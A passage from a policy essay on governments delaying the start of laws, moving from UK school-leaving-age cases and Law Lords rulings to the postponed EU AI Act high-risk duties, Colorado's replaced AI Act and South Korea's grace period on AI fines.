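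For the same reason, raising the leaving age to sixteen earlier might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. Under Thelma Cazalet Keir's amendment, the change would have started by 1949, in secondary moderns that the ministry was steering away from examinations. Grenet's figure of 6 to 7 per cent may not hold for those pupils. It is a better guide to the loss from the 1968 postponement, because the young people who left during the two-year delay were only slightly older than those who had to stay. Some of them would probably have gained a qualification and somewhat higher wages, and the extra preparation came too late to help them.

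## Can a minister be made to start a duty? Court cases and later Acts

Nobody seems to have gone to court to make a minister raise the leaving age to sixteen, although ministers took almost twenty-eight years to find the change practicable. Until 1968 a claimant would have had little to rely on. Between 1968 and 1995 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court as well as a chamber of Parliament, decided three cases that show what judges will do when a minister leaves a power unused or misuses it. A small group of judges, the Law Lords, heard the House's cases.

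### Milk prices and the purpose of an Act

The House of Lords case *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968) arose from a dispute over the price of milk. Farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to a Milk Marketing Board, which paid a different price in each of eleven regions. Farmers in the south-east received 1.19 pence a gallon more than those in the far west. They thought the gap should be about 3½ pence, because transport costs had risen since the board set it. But the board had a fixed sum to share out each year, so paying south-eastern farmers more meant paying other regions less, and those regions had most of the votes.

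The agriculture minister, Fred Peart, could refer complaints to a committee of investigation, but he refused to refer this one. His department said that it raised wide issues, that the farmers should settle it through the board, and that he had "unfettered discretion" anyway. The ministry had been franker in an earlier letter, where it said that if the committee agreed with the farmers, people would expect the minister to act on its report.

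The Law Lords ruled against Peart by four to one. Lord Reid accepted that a minister could turn away some complaints, such as frivolous ones. But Parliament had given him that choice "to promote the policy and objects of the Act", and the committee existed to examine serious complaints like this one. Wanting to avoid an embarrassing report would "plainly be a bad reason" for refusing. A minister also could not protect himself by giving no reasons if the circumstances showed that he was frustrating the Act.

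Peart had to reconsider the complaint on a correct view of the law. Eight days later he told MPs that he was sending it to the committee (Hansard, 1968). The referral did not guarantee the farmers a higher price. Lord Reid said that even if the committee found in their favour, the minister could decide that other public interests mattered more, and the courts could not interfere.

### "Satisfied" in the 1944 Act

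The second case concerned the 1944 Act itself. Section 68 let the education secretary give directions to a local authority if he was "satisfied" that it was acting, or proposing to act, unreasonably. In 1975 the Labour council in Tameside, near Manchester, got approval to make all its secondary schools comprehensive from September 1976. The Conservatives won the council in May 1976 and proposed to keep its five grammar schools for the time being, which meant selecting pupils for 240 places in a year group of about 3,000. On 11 June the education secretary, Fred Mulley, directed the council to carry out the old plan because he thought it was too late to change it without disrupting the schools.

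In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976), the House of Lords refused to enforce the minister's direction. Lord Wilberforce conceded that the word "satisfied" might seem to leave a court nothing to review, and that this could be true of a matter of pure judgement. But where the judgement depended on facts, he said, the court had to ask whether those facts existed and whether the minister had taken them into account. Lord Diplock asked, "did the Secretary of State ask himself the right question", and did he take reasonable steps to find the information he needed to answer it?

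Mulley failed this test. His department had argued that the council could not turn back because it had gone too far in appointing teachers, planning courses and putting up buildings. Wilberforce said these points had been "completely exploded". The old plan would have caused disruption too. At one grammar school that was to become a sixth-form college in September, builders had only laid the foundations of the extension, and a teacher said that many library books would have to be kept in cardboard boxes. Mulley also needed to show that no reasonable council would have done what Tameside proposed, not just that he disagreed with its policy.

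The Labour MP Christopher Price complained that the judges had usurped Parliament's power. He said that Lord Simon, the Lord Chancellor in 1944, had told the Lords that judges should not interfere with section 68 at all (Hansard (1976)). Price opposed the ruling and was recalling a debate more than thirty years old, but his account is a plausible guide to how a court in the 1940s or 1950s would have read "satisfied".

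### A compensation scheme that never started

The closest parallel to the school leaving age provision was *ex p Fire Brigades Union*, decided by the House of Lords in 1995. Since 1964 the government had compensated victims of violent crime under a non-statutory scheme, with awards calculated much as a court would assess damages. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 put the scheme into statute but let the Home Secretary decide when the relevant sections came into force. He did not set a date, at first because the board running the existing scheme was overloaded and asked for a delay.

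In December 1993 the government announced that the sections "will not now be implemented". Michael Howard, the Home Secretary, would instead pay a fixed sum for each type of injury, with nothing extra for lost earnings. He expected this to cost £225 million a year by 2000–01, compared with about £550 million under the statutory scheme. Eleven trade unions and similar bodies, whose members risked injury from violence at work, asked the courts to make him start the statutory scheme and drop his own.

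All five Law Lords refused to order the Home Secretary to start the scheme. The unions argued that he had to do so as soon as it was "administratively practicable", whatever the cost. Lord Mustill replied that a scheme might turn out to have flaws, or the country might no longer be able to afford it. The Act said that the Home Secretary "may" appoint a day, and if Parliament had meant to compel him to act "just as soon as practicable, it could easily have said so". Lord Nicholls agreed that the minister could consider cost. He also thought a judge would need clearer words in the legislation to order a minister, on pain of contempt of court, to bring an Act of Parliament into force.

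However, three of the five judges held that Howard had acted unlawfully. He had no duty to start the scheme, but he did have a duty to keep considering whether to start it. Lord Lloyd said that the minister could decide "when, but not whether". Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that Howard could not give up the power to start the scheme, or set up a rival scheme and then use it as a reason for not starting the statutory one. Howard was about to dismantle the existing board, which would have made it very hard for any successor to start the statutory scheme.

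Lord Keith and Lord Mustill dissented. They thought a later Home Secretary could still reverse the decision, and that it was for Parliament to object. Mustill also saw little use in declaring that Howard must keep the matter under review. A minister could reply that he had reviewed it in depth and reached the same conclusion, and that reply would "in practice be impregnable".

The government withdrew the new scheme, according to an editor's note published by CICAP, the appeals panel for criminal injuries claims. Parliament then passed the Criminal Injuries Compensation Act 1995, which let Howard keep much of his design. The Act allowed a scheme of fixed sums but also provided for some financial losses.

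### How a claim under section 35 might have gone

No judge ever applied these principles to the leaving age of sixteen, so the outcome of such a claim is a matter of argument.

If a parent had sued David Eccles in 1955, the wording of section 35 would have helped their case more than wording like that of the 1988 Act, because it included both "shall" and "practicable". But the minister had a duty to lay an Order only once he was satisfied that the change was practicable, and Eccles was not. The parent could have argued that Eccles had never properly considered the question, but thirteen years before Padfield, a court would probably have taken his word that he had.

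Even with the later cases, the parent could have hoped for little more than an order for Eccles to consider the question properly. He could then have pointed to rising pupil numbers and overcrowded classes and given the same answer. In Tameside the Law Lords rejected a minister's claim to be satisfied because the facts did not support it. Ordering a minister to become satisfied would have gone much further, and a court would have needed evidence so strong that no reasonable minister could doubt the schools were ready.

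A claimant in 1968 would have had a better case. Harold Wilson postponed the change to save money, four weeks before the judgment in Padfield. The claimant could have argued that Parliament had asked ministers to consider whether schools could take the extra pupils, but they had considered only whether it was better to save the money.

The government would first have answered that nothing is practicable without money. The rest of the Act gave this some support, because section 108(3) allowed ministers to delay the leaving age of fifteen only for want of teachers or accommodation, while for sixteen Parliament had chosen the broader word "practicable". The claimant might have replied that it would be odd for the same Act to exclude cost in one place and allow it to be considered in another without saying so.

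That is a fair point, but judges would probably have preferred the broader reading, because otherwise they would have had to tell the Cabinet, two months after a devaluation, which spending cuts it could make. In the Fire Brigades Union case, Sir Thomas Bingham held in the Court of Appeal that the Home Secretary had a duty to start the scheme, but even he accepted its rising cost as a good reason for delay.

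The claim would also have come too early. In January 1968 the leaving age was not due to rise for more than two years, and the government's advisers still expected a shortage of teachers. Wilson had moved a target date that had no legal force, and he could say it was too soon to be satisfied that raising the age was practicable.

It would also have been hard to find a suitable claimant. The unions' members stood to lose compensation, but a fifteen-year-old who wanted another year at school could usually stay anyway. The delay mostly affected pupils who wanted to leave, and they were unlikely to sue for a rule that would keep them in school. A council that had already spent money on preparations might have had a better claim.

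A court might have found section 35 easier to enforce than the 1988 Act in one respect, because it would only have had to order the minister to lay a draft before Parliament, and either House could still have rejected it. But the judges would first have had to decide that the schools were ready, a judgement Parliament had given to the minister.

The 1995 ruling would have been most useful against a government that renounced any plan to raise the school leaving age to sixteen, but no government did. In 1960 Eccles promised to "keep an open mind" about compulsory attendance at county colleges, which is roughly what the Law Lords later required.

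### A deadline for the duty but not for its enforcement

Lord Browne-Wilkinson observed that when Parliament wants to oblige a minister to bring a law into force, it sets a time limit. It set one in the Education and Skills Act 2008, which required young people in England to stay in education or training until eighteen. This duty was separate from the duty to attend school. According to Lincolnshire County Council's *Compulsory school age*, compulsory school age still ends at sixteen, and the 2008 duty does not apply to anyone who already has a level 3 qualification, such as A-levels.

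The education secretary had to start the duty for the first extra year by the day after the school leaving date in 2013, and extend it to eighteen by the same point in 2015. If the minister had made no order, the duty would not have begun automatically, as it would have with a backstop date, but the minister would have broken an express obligation. The unions had been unable to find such an obligation in the 1988 Act. The *Education and Skills Act 2008 (Commencement No. 9 and Transitory Provision) Order* (2013), made on 23 May, started the duty on 28 June, a day before the first deadline.

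By then Parliament had removed the deadline for starting the provisions that would have enforced the duty. Under Chapter 5 of the *Education and Skills Act 2008* (2008), a council could notify a young person in writing if they appeared to be failing in the duty. Further steps could lead to an attendance notice, a penalty and eventually a criminal conviction. The *Education Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011) record that an amendment let the education secretary choose when, if ever, to start this chapter. The amendment also affected duties on employers and parents.

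In late 2014 MPs asked Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, why it was not enforcing the duty. He replied that "we didn't activate one clause of the legislation", according to FE Week's *DfE head defends non-enforcement policy after grilling from MPs*. The "one clause" was in fact a whole chapter, and ministers have still not started it or the employers' duties. The young people's duty is therefore in force without a penalty, unlike attendance at county colleges, which had penalties but no start date.

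The results have been poor. *Keeping young people in learning until the age of 18* (Dickson, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the policy after a decade. Participation among sixteen- to seventeen-year-olds rose slightly, then fell, and was lower the following school year than before the policy, according to the University of Bath's *Policy to keep teens in education until 18 has limited impact*. Missing penalties are only one possible reason. In a presentation the same year, Dickson and Maguire (2025) also blamed spending cuts, especially in local councils, and the loss of other measures that the policy's designers had counted on. Ministers could meet the statutory deadline without maintaining the spending or the other measures.

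### Age checks for pornography

The main duty in Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required commercial pornography sites to check that users in the UK were adults. Parliament set no deadline for the duty and left the start date to ministers. The duty depended on age checks that worked and that people would trust with their privacy. Ministers appointed the British Board of Film Classification as regulator, and it produced guidance on acceptable checks. The government then announced that the duty would begin on 15 July 2019.

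In June 2019 ministers postponed the age checks required by Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 because they had failed to notify the European Commission of part of the rules. In October the culture secretary, Nicky Morgan, announced that the government would not commence Part 3 and would pursue its aims through a broader law on online harms. Ministers did not say on either occasion that the technology did not work. Parliament passed the broader law as the Online Safety Act 2023, which repealed Part 3. Its main age-check duties took effect in 2025, eight years after the 2017 Act.

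Morgan's announcement was close to the one that led to the court case against Howard, and Lord Lloyd might have called it deciding "whether" instead of "when". But Howard had set up a rival scheme without legislation, while Morgan's government proposed to ask Parliament for a replacement, which makes a successful challenge less likely. Children still went without the protection Parliament had approved while they waited for the new law.

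### Nobody keeps a list

The Hansard Society concludes from the Fire Brigades Union case that Parliament, not the courts, is the main safeguard when ministers keep delaying the commencement of a provision. Parliament can only act as a safeguard if it knows which provisions are not yet in force, and governments have rarely been able to tell it.

In 1977 Michael Foot, then Leader of the Commons, told an MP that the government kept no central record and that compiling one would cost too much (Hansard (1977)). In 1993 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, raised the same objection but guessed that about 120 Acts since 1920 were not fully in force (Hansard (1993)). The House of Lords Library's later estimate of 480 is four times as high and covers a shorter period. Mackay was guessing, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth.

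The Lords committee on delegated powers wanted a mechanism to ensure that Acts came into force. In a 1997 debate, a speaker said that Parliament "does not in fact exercise control" over commencement and might struggle to do so even if it knew what had not been commenced (Hansard (1997)). The government later provided figures for Acts passed between 1997 and 2010. When a peer asked in 2018 why it could not provide them for later years, a minister replied that the Cabinet Office held no central list, but promised a note on the subject (Parallel Parliament's *Acts* (2018)).

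Another question, in April 2026, was about how many provisions were dormant and which departments were responsible for them. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), contained no figures, only a statement that each department had to find the resources to keep its own uncommenced legislation "under review". The Law Lords had described the minister's duty in almost the same words in 1995. Without a list of dormant provisions, Parliament cannot easily check whether ministers are performing that duty.

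Lord Norton, a Conservative peer and constitutional scholar, has proposed that ministers report regularly on uncommenced provisions and explain long delays, according to the Hansard Society. He would also give them a deadline for bringing a provision into force. Regular reports would help MPs ask better questions, but the deadlines of 2013 and 2015 suggest that a time limit is more likely to produce a commencement order.

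## The EU AI Act: fixed dates, missing standards and a rejected trigger

The EU's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024. Its last article sets the date on which each part begins to apply, so no minister has to sign an order first. The British Parliament used the same method in 1936 to raise the school leaving age to fifteen, and needed a second Act in 1939 to suspend the change. The EU also needed a second law to postpone some of the AI Act's duties, and that law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to begin.

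The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each law. The law passes only if the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national government ministers, agree on the text.

### The calendar of 2024

The AI Act bans a few practices and places its strictest duties on the "high-risk" systems it allows. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III. *AI Act*, a European Commission web page, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The second is to be a safety component of a product that needs an outside check under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, as in some robot-assisted surgery.

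The table compares the original dates with the current ones, which also appear in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

| Original start | What began or was due to begin | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; a duty to train staff who work with AI | Bans unchanged, with a ninth from 2 December 2026; training duty relaxed |
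| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and most penalties | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the marking of AI-generated content and the duties for Annex III uses | Annex III duties from 2 December 2027; generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add marking |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

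Most of the obligations for high-risk systems fall on providers, usually the companies that develop the systems. Before putting a system on the market, providers must control the quality of their data, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is robust.

### Standards that did not arrive

The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how a company should measure accuracy in a program that ranks job applicants. That detail was supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act.

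The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The deadline was April 2025, which would have left companies sixteen months to apply the standards before the Annex III duties began. The two bodies missed it, according to the European Parliament timeline. In June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development late that month. It covers how a provider organises and checks its own work.

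In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli argues that standards have received too much of the blame. They are voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways. The Act cannot work, however, without enforcement authorities in each member state, and many governments were late in setting these up.

The comparison with 1944 is loose on missing standards. A school cannot take more pupils without somewhere to put them, but a company without a standard can still comply if it devises its own method and persuades a regulator to accept it, which costs more and may not work. Missing assessors are a harder obstacle. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale, and only officially designated bodies may carry it out. If no such body existed for a type of system, its maker might have no lawful way to sell it.

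The EU had already started one set of duties without standards. Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, took effect under the Act in August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It pointed companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following standards would.

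### The Commission's trigger

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Estonian ministries received the full text in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from the country's Government Office (Riigikantselei). Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. They would apply six months after the decision for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for Annex I products, and each group had its own backstop date.

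In the terms of the start-date formula, S = min(C + L, B), where C is the date of the Commission's decision:

Annex III uses: S = the earlier of (C + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

Annex I products: S = the earlier of (C + 12 months) and 2 August 2028

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 December 2026, the duties for CV-sorting software would have begun on 1 June 2027 and those for surgical robots on 1 December 2027. If it had waited until 1 September 2027, the six months would have ended in March 2028, after the backstop date, so the backstop would have applied and providers of CV software would have had three months to prepare. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the Annex III date, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed either date.

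The trigger combined parts of two provisions of the 1944 Act. The Commission had to be satisfied about the state of preparations before the high-risk duties could start early, just as the minister had to be before the leaving age could rise to sixteen under section 35. The trigger also set a last date that the Commission could not extend, as section 108(3) did for the minister and the leaving age of fifteen. But if the Commission did nothing, the high-risk duties would begin on the latest possible date, whereas if the minister did nothing, the leaving age would rise to fifteen on the earliest possible date and never rise to sixteen.

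The Commission's condition was also looser than the shortage of teachers or accommodation in section 108(3). According to the proposal's recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and Commission guidelines. The Commission could therefore have declared the measures adequate without any harmonised standards, or withheld its decision when most of the standards were ready.

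Under section 35, either the Commons or the Lords could at least veto the minister's Order, and he had to lay one once he was satisfied. The Commission's text gave the European Parliament and the Council no veto over the decision and set no date by which the Commission had to decide. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, since it had requested the standards and was responsible for the guidelines, some of which were about to be late too.

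### Why the governments wanted dates

By February 2026 Cyprus, which was chairing the Council of the European Union, had circulated a compromise text that deleted the trigger and turned the two backstops into ordinary start dates. Twenty-one governments sent written comments, which the Council published as *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

Germany gave the fullest reasons. It thought the trigger "risks adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty", and that only fixed extensions would let companies prepare properly. It accepted, though, that support for companies had to come in time, especially the standards, and that the Commission's idea "in principle goes into the right direction". If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the law to give criteria for judging whether the tools were adequate. It also wanted the member states to have a stronger role in that judgement,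 since their authorities would have to police most of the systems.

Estonia wrote that deadlines "must be clear and fixed, rather than flexible". Ireland considered fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, Sweden strongly supported the new dates, and Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines". Finland warned that companies and public bodies needed to know the new rules well before August 2026.

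Nobody knew when the standards would be ready, when the Commission would make its decision, or whether the proposal would pass. In its client guide *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the law firm William Fry recommended that companies keep preparing for the high-risk duties. This was sensible advice, but it meant that the trigger could not save a cautious company much work until Parliament and the Council had decided on the proposal.

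Some of the same governments were less supportive of deadlines that applied to them. In February 2026 Germany suggested extending the August 2025 deadline for the rules on national supervisory authorities, or having the Commission hold off on legal action against states that had missed it. Ireland asked the Council to consider the idea. The final law kept the original date.

These comments explain the Council's position better than Parliament's. The recitals that both institutions adopted attribute the postponement to late standards, guidance and national authorities, but the recital that sets the new dates does not mention the trigger.

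### What the trigger could have added

The case for the trigger was that companies should not have to obey a rule before the tools for obeying it exist, and William Fry described its purpose as preventing that gap. But it would have done so only until December 2027, when the backstop would have started the Annex III duties even if the standards were still missing, as the fixed date will.

The legislators kept the Commission's two backstops as their fixed dates, so the trigger could have made the duties start earlier than they now will, but not later. If the tools had been ready early in 2027, people applying for jobs or loans could have had the Act's protection several months sooner. Companies now have until December 2027 to comply, however quickly the standards arrive.

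This advantage was real but probably small. One standard had been published by October 2026, and the trigger would have made no difference to Annex III unless the Commission confirmed by early June 2027 that the tools were adequate. The Commission could have relied on guidelines instead, but it had just asked for a delay because standards and other tools were missing, and companies would have objected to an early start without them. Ministers in the 1950s had shown how slowly a certifier may move when nothing forces a decision. The governments gave up a modest chance of an earlier start in return for dates that companies and inspectors could plan around.

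They could also have set an earlier fixed date. Germany preferred a twelve-month extension for both groups, which would have started the Annex III duties in August 2027, four months before the date they chose.

Austria wanted to keep the original dates and delay only the penalties. Until the penalties began, authorities could have advised companies and ordered corrections. The Act already did this for general-purpose models, whose makers had duties a year before the Commission could fine them. Austria's plan would have given the public some protection from August 2026, and regulators would have learned from real cases which requirements were hard to meet without standards. But companies would still have had to comply without the standards, and those that ignored their duties would have risked little until the fines began. Teenagers in England who ignore the unenforced duty to stay in education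 until eighteen are in a similar position.

The Commission did not publish a formal assessment comparing these possibilities. It described its amendments as technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But it could have compared options for the start date. A trigger, a fixed extension and a delay limited to penalties would have had different costs for companies and different effects on the people whose applications the systems are used to assess.

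### The Regulation of July 2026

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council agreed on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The research service's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which is earlier than both decisions recorded in the Regulation.

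The duties for Annex III uses now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

Changing the dates took eight months, and the original deadline put pressure on the negotiators as well as on companies. Spain and others wanted to use the amendment to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the amendment. Finland opposed adding any new bans because negotiations might run closer to August. If they had run past 2 August 2026, the Annex III duties would have begun with the standards still missing. The final text included the ban, which took effect on 2 December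 2026.

The final text also set some new deadlines for the Commission. It must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits with product safety law, and guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems after sale. Providers of Annex III systems will have only three months to use the monitoring guidance before their own deadline. Denmark had noticed that the compromise text seemed to postpone the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which had been overdue since 2 February 2026. The final text exempts the provision on those guidelines from the postponement, so the Commission did not get an extension as the companies did.

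The Regulation sets no such deadline for the standards themselves. Estonia had asked for wording that would oblige the Commission to provide standards, specifications and guidelines early enough for companies to adjust before the new dates. Instead, under a recital, the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place "in due time", but recitals do not create duties of their own. A new paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" for products that fall under both the AI Act and other safety laws. This could eventually save manufacturers from testing the same product twice, but it also gives more work to standards bodies that are already late.

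As with the county colleges, only one side faces penalties. Under the amended AI Act, a company that is not ready in December 2027 can be fined, while the standards bodies have no comparable reason to hurry.

### Systems already on the market

The postponement will also have effects after the duties begin, because most high-risk systems already on sale by then will not have to comply. Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market before the start date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption has no general end date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed.

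The exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a CV-sorting program on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the program for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not change the design. The sixteen extra months therefore give companies more time to bring exempt systems to market. An early decision under the Commission's trigger would have shortened this period, which is another argument for the trigger.

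The 1944 Act likewise exempted children who had already left school at fourteen, but they grew up, and every later year group came under the new rule. By contrast, organisations can keep using an exempt AI system to assess new applicants.

Spain objected in its comments to the Council that this exemption left older systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". It proposed that all of them should comply by August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Spain called the change highly desirable but not a red line, and the other governments did not adopt it.

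"Devoid" is too strong, because the Act's bans and data protection law apply to old and new systems alike. The exemption may also matter less for software that companies frequently rebuild than for products that stay in use unchanged for a long time, since a significant design change brings in the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment. This gives companies a reason to put off significant changes, even ones that would make a system fairer or safer.

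### Whether the extra time will help

Critics who disagree about the AI Act itself have found fault with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive, especially its demands on high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has gained time but left the burdensome rules largely unchanged. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which draws on a joint analysis by several European organisations, supports the rules. It argues that the Commission should have delivered standards, guidance and strong enforcement instead of reopening a law whose safeguards had barely begun to apply. The Good Lobby (2026) suggests that a package presented as simplification might have made matters more complicated.

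The obvious reply to Raposo is that the delay was never meant to change what the Act requires. Companies lacked standards and, in some countries, a regulator, and both problems can improve with time even if the requirements stay the same. Starting on the original date would have made companies pay for methods they might have had to replace once the standards appeared. Besides imposing the delay, the Regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, let smaller companies supply simpler documentation, and made it easier for existing product assessors to qualify for AI work.

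AlgorithmWatch's complaint is harder to answer, because the delay does not itself produce the missing standards. The two extra years that schools gained in 1968 were useful mainly because the training colleges kept producing teachers. In the EU, one standard had been published by October 2026, eighteen months after all of them were first due. The Commission's proposal treated six months as a reasonable period for Annex III providers to adapt and twelve for Annex I manufacturers. By that rough measure, the main standards would need to be ready by about 2 June 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2027 for the second.

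If the standards are not ready, companies will have good reason to ask for another extension, since legislators have already granted one on the same grounds. Each extension makes the next date harder to believe, as Ellen Wilkinson warned in 1947. A company deciding in early 2027 how much to spend on compliance has to judge whether the EU will keep to the December 2027 deadline. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already seen competitors that waited get sixteen more months.

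## Colorado, South Korea and the White House accord

Companies in the EU that put off preparing for the AI Act gained at least a year. Companies in Colorado that waited gained more, because the state legislature postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it applied to anyone.

### Colorado: two dates that did not hold

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act in May 2024. The law firm Alston & Bird describes it as the first comprehensive AI law in any American state. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and the like. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Act also required annual impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI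 Act With New Framework*.

These duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. Polis had signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before then. They could not agree on changes in the ordinary session of 2025, and in a special session that year they agreed only to postpone the start to 30 June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

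The EU postponed its duties on companies because standards and regulators were late. Colorado's legislators disagreed about whether companies should have these duties at all, a dispute that five more months of preparation could not settle. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry said the Act would drive companies out of the state.

In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, which published a draft the following March. The legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old one would have taken effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

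By then Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the 2024 Act as unconstitutional, with the support of the US Department of Justice, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge had stayed its enforcement, according to the technology firm Enterprise DNA. xAI wanted a judge to stop a law, unlike the English claimants of 1995, who wanted judges to make a minister start one. The stay cannot explain the terms of the new law, since the draft was already about six weeks old. But it must have weakened the supporters of the old Act, who could no longer count on it being enforced from 30 June if the talks failed.

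Under the new law, a business that turns down a job applicant with the help of an automated tool must disclose the data the tool relied on. If the applicant asks, the business must also offer a meaningful review by a person, as Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* describes. The old Act made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, and relies much more on the person affected to notice that something is wrong. But it has no exemption for small businesses that use AI, so some firms that could largely ignore the old Act now have to prepare.

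Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new start date of 1 January. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The legal news site LawFuel reports that enforcement depends on rules the attorney general has yet to make, and that the court's stay affects this step too. The duties could therefore begin on 1 January with nobody able to enforce them. LawFuel advises companies to follow the text of the statute and assume that the date will hold. That is prudent, but companies that did the same for the 2024 Act now have to check how much of their work is still useful.

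Still, the fixed date probably benefited the public. The strict Act would have begun if the legislature had done nothing, so its opponents had to keep negotiating. If the start date had been left to the governor, he might never have set one, given his reservations, and the Act could have stayed out of force like the cap on social care costs in England. Instead, people in Colorado are due to get a weaker set of rights eleven months late.

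### South Korea: duties without fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. In autumn 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, faced calls to suspend the duties before they began. The ministry refused but offered a grace period on fines (Yoo 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

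According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, three groups of duties have been in force since then. Providers of generative AI must be open about its use, including by labelling its output. "High-impact" systems are also subject to transparency and governance rules. Developers of the largest models have safety duties, but these depend on how much computing power was used in training, so they cover few systems.

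The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. A company can be fined for failing to label AI-generated content. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists fines for refusing an inspection, disobeying a corrective order or failing to appoint a domestic representative when required.

Accounts differ on how long the grace period for these fines will last. Cooley says one year. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports "at least one year", and IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls it "multi-year". If "at least" is right, as most accounts say, the fines can start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, with no deadline for starting them. Britain's Education Act of 1918 left the start date for the school leaving age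 of fourteen open in the same way, and the Board of Education did not bring it into force until 1922.

It is also unclear how the ministry will enforce the Act in the meantime. Yoo reports that the grace period covers fact-finding investigations as well as fines. AlgeriaTech, a weaker source, says the ministry can still investigate, issue corrective orders and suspend a dangerous service. Both may be right if the Act gives the ministry these powers but the ministry has chosen not to use them for now.

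The IAPP article, a critical analysis from an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". On that reading, the ministry granted most of the moratorium it had formally rejected. This is slightly overstated, because companies' lawyers will generally tell them to obey a law in force, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* already advises American firms to assess their compliance before launching a product there. Even if the ministry imposed a fine of $20,400, it would mean little to a large AI company. An order to suspend a service would matter far more, so the doubt about investigations is more serious than the pause in fines.

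There appear to be no public figures on how many companies comply. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says only that many implementation problems remain. The ministry has opened a support desk, which should help it learn what rules confuse people, but the companies that contact it are mostly those trying to comply. If the ministry is also holding back from investigations, it will know little about the other companies when it decides whether to end the grace period.

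### The White House accord

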